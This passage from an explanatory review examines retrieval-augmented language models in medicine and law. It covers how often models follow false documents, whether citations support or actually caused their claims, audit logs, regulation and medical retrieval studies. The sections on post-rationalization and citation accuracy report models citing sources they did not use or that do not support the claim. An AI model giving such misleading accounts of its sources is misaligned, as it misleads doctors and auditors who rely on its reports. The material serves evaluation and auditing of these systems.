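| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a true document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |

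Claude Opus and GPT-4o used true documents equally well, but Opus accepted false ones about half as often. A model can therefore resist false documents and still benefit from true ones.

Models followed the document somewhat less often when they were more confident in their first answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence by the answer's average token probability, in the three models for which it was available. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

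All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 98%. These rates include questions the models could not have answered correctly on their own, since GPT-5.5 got only 62% right without help. Lack of knowledge does not explain the rates, however, because when the prompt restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model still followed the false sentence 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong.

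Familiarity with the subject mattered more when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed the false sentence on 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of well-known ones, and GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically.

Instructions had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time.

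These were bare one-sentence claims, and instructions protect less well against a persuasive passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) established what each model believed and then wrote multiple-choice questions around those beliefs. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer 89% of the time if the passage agreed with its beliefs, 34% if the passage plausibly contradicted them, and 72% if the contradiction was absurd. When told to use only the passage, it made the opposite error, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its beliefs.

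Earlier studies disagreed about whether models rely on what they learned in training or follow a passage that contradicts it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore conflicting text. Jeripity Venkata attributes much of the disagreement to the quality of the false passages. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues changed only one name in a passage, and models kept their old answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used passages written from scratch to support the false answer, as a competent forger would, and models followed about 96% of them.

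Small models are especially easy to mislead. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading a passage containing a planted false answer. About 60% repeated the false answer and 4% were correct. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and four other models on about 2,100 listed companies, sometimes supplying another firm's description under the company's name. The models often copied the false details, though larger ones generally did so less.

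Havaldar and Santus also found that giving models correct descriptions did not close the gap between markets. Models with less latent knowledge of a market's companies still tended to do worse on those companies when given the correct text. Latent knowledge therefore affects how well a model uses even a good source. Magesh and colleagues anticipate a similar problem in law, where a model trained on far more text about a general rule than about an exception may apply the rule even when the retrieved text sets out the exception.

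### How far should a model defer to its sources?

A model will repeat false passages if it always follows its documents, and outdated rules if it always relies on memory. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as Wu and colleagues found when they tried an adjustment on GPT-4o. Their software kept the answer from memory whenever its token probability ranked higher among answers from memory than the document-based answer's ranked among document-based answers. Errors from accepting a false document fell from 30% to 11% of all conflicts between memory and documents, while errors from rejecting a true one rose from 2% to 8.5%.

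Whether a model should always defer to retrieved documents depends on how often they are right when they disagree with it. In the same tests, Claude Opus kept a correct answer 58.5% of the time when shown a false document, and kept a wrong answer 4.2% of the time when shown a true one. Always deferring would make the first group of answers wrong and the second right, so it would improve accuracy only if true documents outnumbered false ones by more than about 14 to 1 among the disagreements (58.5 divided by 4.2). For GPT-4o, which was worse at spotting false documents, the ratio is 8 to 1.

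A well-maintained collection may not reach that ratio. Suppose that 1% of its passages are wrong, that the model's memory is wrong on 5% of questions, and that the errors are unrelated. In 100 questions, the passage will correct the model about five times and contradict a right answer about once, a ratio of only 5 to 1. If the model's memory is wrong on only 1% of questions, the ratio falls to 1 to 1. As a model's memory improves, a disagreement is more likely to mean that the passage is wrong.

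This calculation overstates the value of the model's memory in the cases that matter most to a clinic or a law firm. When a rule has just changed, many of the model's errors will be on the points that the new documents correct. The altered documents were also easier to reject than most real ones, since some gave ten times the true dose, but the old NHS page and the current metformin label are both plausible. To tell which rule is in force, the model needs each document's date and issuing body, which the software can supply only if it kept them when it split the documents into chunks.

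## Can a user or an auditor check where an answer came from?

A doctor can check a single metformin dose by opening the linked label, but an auditor has to judge thousands of such answers and needs a way to measure how often the linked sources support them. The auditor may also want to know how the system arrived at an answer, which a link to a supporting source does not show.

### Citation precision and recall

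*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined the two usual measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. The table applies both measures to an invented answer with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
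| The maximum at an eGFR of 38 is 1000 mg a day | UK label; US safety announcement of 2016 | The label does; the announcement lists no ceiling |
| The patient should take it in two or three doses | UK label | Yes |
| The drug is ruled out below an eGFR of 30, and KDIGO released a draft diabetes guideline in 2026 | UK label; KDIGO's draft | Each supports one half |
| If the kidneys fail, the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis | None | No |

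Three of the four claims are fully supported, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations count as supporting, so precision is 80%. Two of those four each support only half of a claim, but they count because together they support all of it. An auditor who counted only citations that support a whole claim on their own would get a precision of 40% for the same answer, so a published precision figure means little unless the rule for partial support is stated with it.

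The fourth claim is true but lowers recall because it has no citation for the doctor to open. Neither measure depends on whether the claims are true, so an answer that repeated the outdated NHS page and cited it would score 100% on both. Each measure is also easy to raise in ways that lower the other. As Liu and colleagues point out, a response that cited every page on the internet would have high recall and very low precision.

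In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers, and human annotators checked whether the citations supported the text. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision), and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall). Precision had a strong negative correlation with how helpful people found the answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied closely from their sources, which made the text easy to support but often irrelevant to the query. Those systems are now out of date, but researchers still use the measures.

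### Did the model use the source it cites?

A model may write a dose from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper counts a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document was also among those the model received and had a causal effect on the statement.

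In the paper's example, a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this outright, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that answered from its training might cite either, because both contain the word "Berlin". If it cites the first, its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from that document, so nobody can tell from the text whether the document was used.

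Citations that software adds to a finished answer can be correct, but Wallat and colleagues call them unfaithful by design because the system did not use the cited document to write the answer. Citations that a system generates along with the text may be faithful, but this is not guaranteed.

Wallat and colleagues tested one such system, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained by its maker to produce cited answers. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

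*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its prompt. Citations moved to the altered document for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

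They also ran the same documents without the planted words, a control that the earlier test lacked. This made a large difference for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited these 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but it had cited all of them before, so the high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. Counting only cases where the citation moved to the particular claim gave 11% to 20%. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues report for such documents may therefore be too high.

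Neither experiment measures how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, although both papers tend to present their figures as if they did. Planting words in a passage makes it look more like a source for the claim. If the model then cites that passage instead, it must be choosing citations partly by matching words, but this does not show that it wrote the original answer from memory.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of the same model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. The training did not help: given fixed passages, these versions moved their citations about as often as the original model or slightly more often. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

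A doctor may not care whether the model read a dose from the label or recalled it from training, as long as it matches the label. An auditor needs to know, because maintaining the document collection keeps the system right only if the model uses those documents. Suppose the regulator lowers the limit from 1000 mg to 850 mg and the hospital loads the new label. A system that reads its sources will change its answer, but one that writes from memory will still give 1000 mg and link to a label that contradicts it. The auditor can check for this in advance by changing the limit to 900 mg in a test copy of the label and asking again. Wallat and colleagues propose much the same condition: altering the relevant passage should change either the answer or the evidence behind it.

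### How often do citations hold up?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that readers need to know whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for their purpose. It argues that ordinary citation displays often show only whether the source exists.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, software that measures how well the sources a model cites support its answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an account of an earlier version, the software first generates questions like those people ask on medical forums. It then collects a model's answer and sources, splits the answer into single statements, and has a language model check each statement against the sources. This checker agreed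 with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

The study in *Nature Communications* covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own sources, and some sources contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. These two figures suggest that unsupported statements tend to occur together in the same answers. If they were spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement therefore has more reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

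Newer models seldom invent sources, but they still cite them incorrectly. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a study in which Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models with web search write 270 reviews of cardiology topics. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. GPT-5.5 got 11.5% of its references wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 29.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 29.6%. Of these errors, only 0.6% were fabricated papers, while 77% were references with a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

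A wrong number in a reference can link the reader to an unrelated paper, even if the paper the model named supports the claim. This differs from citing a real paper for a claim it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes these errors. A reader who only checks that the link works will miss the mistake. The figures also don't show how many of the correct references supported the sentences that cited them.

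Research agents search many times and write a long report. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pages they cite support their claims, using 14 models and 130 research questions. For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The page supported the claim less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

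Their method probably makes these numbers look worse than they are. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence in that passage, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all. The judging model marked uncertain cases as failures. They also cut sources to 5,000 characters when judging their topic, and if the fact check used the same shortened text, it would have missed anything further down the page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* cites much higher figures from DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions. There, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another test, drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

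Comparisons within one method are safer. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, even though the links still worked and were on topic. They attribute the fall to information overload. The rule about uncited sentences may also lower the scores of longer reports more, so the scoring could explain some of the fall. Either way, a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is well supported.

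### What each approach leaves to inspect

A retrieval-grounded system can keep a log of each answer. A useful log records the user's question, every query the model wrote, the version of the document collection, the retrieved passages in order, the full prompt, the model version, and the answer with its citations. It also records each tool request and result, such as the age, sex and creatinine value that the model entered into the eGFR calculator. With this log, an auditor who finds a wrong dose can work out which part of the system to repair.

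| What the log shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| The collection did not hold the current label | Maintenance of the collection |
| The collection held the label, but the search did not return it | Search or splitting into chunks |
| The model received the right table but gave a dose from another row | The model's reading |
| The dose is right, but the link leads to another document | Citation |

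The same idea applies to systems in which several agents pass work along. An error in the final report may have entered several steps earlier, so *Who is the Agent to Blame? (2026)* samples sentences from each agent in three open-source research systems and estimates each agent's mistake rate separately.

Asking the question again can't replace a log, because both web pages and answers change. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues, who repeated Google searches and found a 33% rate of inconsistency in whether an AI summary appeared. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked nine chatbots the same 30 questions five times each. Claude gave ten references every time, while the number from DeepSeek varied.

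Logs may contain patients' details, so a hospital has to protect them and decide how long to keep them. They also record what the model received but not what it used. Even if a log shows the right label in the prompt and "1000 mg" in the answer, the model may have ignored the label.

A self-contained system can also keep a log, but it would contain only the question, the answer, the score, the threshold and the model version. An auditor can use these to validate the score across many answers. If 1,000 graded answers had scores close to 94%, the auditor could estimate the true accuracy of answers with such scores to within about 1.5 percentage points. With 100 answers, the margin would be nearly five points. A hospital could reasonably use the result to decide whether to adopt the system.

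The score still gives the doctor no reason to believe one particular dose. A set of saved samples comes closest, since it shows the doctor the competing doses, but it doesn't show which is right.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

A closed-book answer has its origins in the text the model was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches this text for them. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that publishes its training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

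The software looks for stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. Scanning all the data would be far too slow, so the developers first sort every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. A search can then halve the remaining candidates at each step, so it needs only about 42 steps to search 4.6 trillion positions. For each token in the answer, the software finds the longest match that starts there, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

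Most matches are common phrases. To find the more interesting ones, the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match, which gives the lowest products to long matches and those with rare words. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every twenty tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. For each match, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by BM25 against the question and answer. The process takes about four and a half seconds. A judging model gave the top document an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

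In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace highlights the words and lists documents that contain them, often with the original web page's URL. The user can then judge whether the page is trustworthy.

A match proves that those words were in the training data. According to the paper, a match does not show that the document caused the answer, and users should not treat it as a citation or supporting evidence. A popular falsehood will match many documents. If the model wrote "do not use metformin below an eGFR of 45", OLMoTrace might find the old NHS page. That would help an auditor explain the error, but it could mislead a doctor who took the match as confirmation.

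The absence of a match proves little, because the software finds only identical wording and a model can paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets (2026)* tested the method on computer code with renamed variables. The method did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. It also requires the complete training data, which the makers of the leading closed models do not publish, so a hospital that uses one of those models cannot trace answers this way.

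### What the rules require

Under American law, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation without relying primarily on the software. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets this criterion. The guidance is not binding, but a developer who ignores it risks having to seek authorization for the software as a device.

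The FDA recommends that the software identify its sources, such as a clinical guideline with its date or version, describe in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm, and show the doctor any missing or unexpected patient data. One of the FDA's examples, software that recommends how to use a prescription drug in line with the current version of its label, is close to the metformin case. In a footnote, the FDA adds that the software should keep such information up to date, display its source prominently and give the user a way to reach the latest version.

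A retrieval-grounded system can meet these recommendations fairly directly. A closed-book system could describe its validation, but it could not name the dated document that a particular dose came from. The guidance permits other ways of enabling review, so it does not exclude closed-book systems, though it is unclear what the doctor would review.

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the doctor must act. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion even if its citations are good. The National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings.

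The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, but most of those duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026)*, which amends the Act, postponed them in July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The list includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not tools that help law firms do the same. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

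Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and users to keep those logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the Act specifies what the log must contain, including the database searched and the input that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, it specifies only the log's purposes, such as detecting risks and monitoring performance. The developer of a medical RAG system would have to decide whether those purposes require saving the retrieved passages. Technical standards may settle this, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

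Article 13 will require instructions that state a system's accuracy and help its users interpret the output. A well-validated confidence score would help meet that duty, and the Act does not require a source for each claim. Article 50, which already applies, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and providers to mark generated content so that software can recognize it. From these disclosures, a doctor can learn that a machine wrote "1000 mg", but not where the figure came from.

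Lawyers have a stricter duty to check, whatever tool they use. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), how much a lawyer must check depends on the AI tool and the task. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. A confidence score cannot meet that duty, and a link helps only if the lawyer opens the case, confirms that it supports the argument and checks whether a later court has overruled it.

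### Do people open the sources?

All of these rules assume that a professional who can check an answer will do so. The evidence on ordinary users is discouraging. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages (2026)* found that people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to result pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The study was observational, and many searches are too trivial to need checking, so it doesn't show that summaries cause people to stop checking.

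Ouyang and Narechania gave participants a clearer reason to check references by asking 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of each answer. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a system whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate. Tracking the cursor misses some attention because students can read a source's name without hovering over it, and 12 students are too few for precise estimates.

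Doctors have more reason to check, but they may not do it by reading the source. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, physicians described checking answers against their own knowledge, rereading them, or challenging the model with further questions. One described this as a gut feeling: "It looks right. I can use this one." A gut feeling would catch an absurd dose but not a plausible one taken from the wrong row of a table. Others looked at the references. One used Perplexity because it lists its sources, and judged the answer partly by which sites appeared. Looking at which sites appear is a reasonable test of authority, but it does not establish that a site supports the claim.

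Many researchers don't check sources either. In a survey for *GhostCite (2026)*, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. Respondents might prefer to hide these habits, so the true rates could be higher.

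Software could do some of the checking before an answer reaches the reader. In the cardiology study by Shin and colleagues, a system based on a language model checked 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. Most readers do far less checking than this, but the study covered references in only one specialty.

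## What does the evidence show in medicine?

The most direct way to test whether retrieval helps is to give a model the same questions with and without documents. Kim, Sohn and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025, revised 2026), a study led from Yale. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question twice, once with retrieved passages and once without, giving 800 answers in total.

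Each question came with a list of about ten must-have statements (1,924 in all), each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Nine medical students judged whether each retrieved passage supported each must-have statement and which passages the models had cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether the statements in the answers were true and whether the answers covered the must-have statements. They did not know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval. The two groups made 80,482 judgements in total.

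### Where a medical search loses the evidence

The document collection held 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. For each question, the software ran one search, using an embedding model trained on PubMed searches, and gave the language model the top 16 passages. Kim and colleagues chose this design, which they call conventional RAG, after surveying 35 published medical systems.

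| | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have facts supported by at least one passage | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Exam questions did worse, probably because they describe a patient without giving the diagnosis. The passage needed to answer the question names the disease but may share few of the question's words or ideas, so a search for similar text misses it. Some results were irrelevant. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

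The models then left out more of the evidence when they chose what to cite. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received and Llama cited 27.4%, and more than half of the passages they cited were irrelevant. For Llama, 34.5% of references did not come from any retrieved passage. The researchers searched for a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

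Kim and colleagues counted a passage as irrelevant if it contained nothing the answer needed, whereas SourceCheckup tests whether a source supports the claim attached to it. A citation could therefore be irrelevant by Kim and colleagues' definition and still support its own sentence. Some citations failed both tests. For example, a GPT-4o answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used 400 mg to measure how the body processes the drug, without examining safety.

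With retrieval, the share of answers that contained no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Answers averaged about 20 statements, and one false statement was enough for an answer to fail this test. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models. GPT-4o's drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another about what was true. These results are good evidence that conventional retrieval did not help on these questions, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

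The effect on omissions is easier to trace. The next table shows how much of the must-have content the answers covered, counting partly covered facts as half.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, closed-book | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, closed-book | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
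| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

The bottom row is the most informative because it shows that when the search missed a fact, Llama often left it out, even though it had supplied the same fact from latent knowledge when it had no documents. A doctor would have trouble spotting such an omission, since an answer that leaves out a contraindication can still read well. The difference between the upper two rows is harder to interpret. A model that states a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it, so the rows would differ somewhat even if citing had no effect.

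### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then addressed each weakness. To improve the search, they had the model first answer the question without documents, then used that answer and its reasoning as the search query instead of the question. If this draft names a disease, the search can find passages about it. To remove irrelevant passages, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the experts' judgements to identify passages that contain supporting evidence. This filter examines the top 256 results and gives the model the best of those it accepts. If it accepts none, the model answers without documents.

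They tested the repaired system on questions that were not used to build it. These included 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA journals, which describe a case and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

| Model | Benchmarks: closed-book | Conventional | Repaired | JAMA cases: closed-book | Conventional | Repaired |
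|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The repairs beat conventional retrieval for all nine models, but their benefit over no retrieval was smaller for stronger models and disappeared for the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 27B. Conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases by 5.0 points, or about a third more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what textbooks and benchmarks contain, so the passages add little and can still mislead. Developers have since released models stronger than GPT-5.4, and these would probably gain even less from this kind of retrieval on similar questions.

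Choosing a better model also helped more than improving the search. Even with both repairs, Llama 8B did worse than Llama 70B did without documents.

Accuracy also depended on the source of the documents. Only the full collection helped both Llama models on every type of question. Using only textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases, as did using only Wikipedia.

The repaired search improved accuracy overall but was still unreliable. In a sample of JAMA cases that experts checked, 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant and would have misled an auditor. Searching with the model's own draft can also return evidence that supports a mistake in the draft. In one child's case, the model favoured parvovirus in its draft, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

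### What the benchmarks leave out

Despite their results, Kim and colleagues still see reasons to use retrieval with strong models. They argue that the best reasons involve recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's records, which a model cannot have learned in training and which benchmarks like theirs rarely test. The metformin rules are an example. A benchmark written in 2015 would have marked the old limits as correct, and a new label would have counted as a misleading passage.

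The reply is logically convincing, since a model's internal knowledge can't include a patient's latest blood test, but the study didn't test it. A search that finds nothing relevant for 31% of ordinary questions may also miss a new guideline. Kim and colleagues warn that the evidence useful to a strong model may be more specialized and therefore harder to find.

The study's test closest to clinical practice used 2,019 dermatology consultations from Yale's hospitals. Two Llama models read the notes, without photographs, and listed possible diagnoses. The smaller model's first diagnosis matched a documented one 10.5 percentage points more often with repaired retrieval than without, and the larger model's 5.3 points more often. The retrieved documents were still general textbooks and papers, so the test doesn't show whether retrieving a patient's own records helps.

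Anyone using a retrieval system should therefore compare it with the same model without retrieval, on the kind of question it will face, and repeat the comparison whenever the model or the document collection changes. A hospital that showed in 2024 that retrieval helped GPT-4o has little reason to assume that it will also help GPT-4o's successor.

### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning?

If strong models know most of the medicine in these tests, many of their errors must have another cause. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), whose lead author is a different Kim, tested 11 models on seven tasks and attributes errors mainly to reasoning. It defines hallucination broadly, to include answers that could change a clinical decision and are false, logically inconsistent or unsupported by clinical evidence.

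The main remedy was chain-of-thought prompting, which in its simplest form adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.6% to more than 97%, removing at least three-quarters of the model's errors without any outside source. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about cause or timing, such as confusing which event led to another, rather than gaps in knowledge.

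The four models trained on medical text gave hallucination-free answers less often than the seven general-purpose models, with medians of 51.3% and 76.6%. Age and size explain some of this gap, because several medical models in the study's first version were adaptations of early, fairly small Llama models. But in the Yale tests, Google's medical model MedGemma 27B scored 71.4% closed-book, compared with 78.2% for the general-purpose Qwen3.5 27B.

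That first version, from March 2025, compared reasoning prompts with two forms of retrieval: drawing related facts from a medical knowledge graph and running a Google search. Reasoning prompts gave recent models moderate but consistent gains. The effect of search varied by model. It produced the best result of all with Gemini 2.0 Thinking but added less for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, while some older models that started from a low baseline gained more. The researchers suggest that retrieval helps less when a model has trouble reconciling the retrieved passages with its stored knowledge.

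Med-HALT, the test behind this comparison, mixes very different tasks. Some test whether a model notices that a question is nonsense or that none of the listed answers is right. Others ask for the title of the article with a given PubMed number, which a model can find by searching but not by reasoning. Med-HALT also deducts only a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, guessing is then worthwhile at any confidence above 20%, so even a blind guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right, raises the expected score.

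The finding about reasoning also depends on the material. Physicians in the first version marked answers about published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The prompt in these cases supplies much of what the model needs, so mistakes in connecting facts will be more common than in questions about a drug approved last month. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, also urges caution about the figure because it comes from one study and one dataset.

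Still, the two studies agree that in established medicine, a strong model is more likely to go wrong by misusing what it knows than by not knowing it, and that time to reason may help it more than another textbook passage. This finding doesn't cover rules that changed after training.

### Internal signals on licensing exams

Unlike the two studies above, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested whether a model's own signals reveal its remaining errors. It used questions from medical licensing exams in several languages. On the American exam, accuracy ranged from about 60% for small models to nearly 90% for GPT-4o.

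The AUROC for token probability was 0.82 for GPT-4, 0.84 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.87 for GPT-4o. Srey and colleagues had measured only 0.61 for the same signal with Llama 3.1 8B on a medical exam. The questions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that token probability predicts errors in medicine better in larger models.

Entropy did about as well as token probability, which is unsurprising for multiple-choice questions because a model that puts 94% of its probability on one option has little left to spread over the others. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 70B.

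Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its doubt scores separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87. If the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that withholds 80 of the 100 wrong answers will also withhold about 200 right ones. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 10% to just under 3%, but the model declines to answer more than a quarter of the questions.

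Exams also make these signals look better than they would in clinical use. Every exam question has one settled answer among a few listed options, whereas a doctor's question may rest on a false premise, require three facts at once or concern a rule that changed last year.

### A cancer agent with tools

Some of the information a doctor needs isn't in any document until someone measures it. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (*Nature Cancer*, 2025), Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues gave GPT-4 tools that outline tumours on scans and predict genetic changes from microscope slides. Other tools look up mutations in the cancer database OncoKB, search PubMed and Google, or do arithmetic. After using its tools, the agent searches about 6,800 oncology documents and writes an answer with citations.

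In one case, the agent outlined the tumour on scans from two dates and found that its area had grown by a factor of 3.89. It also looked up the patient's mutations in OncoKB.

The test used 20 simulated patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system, and four medical experts marked the answers.

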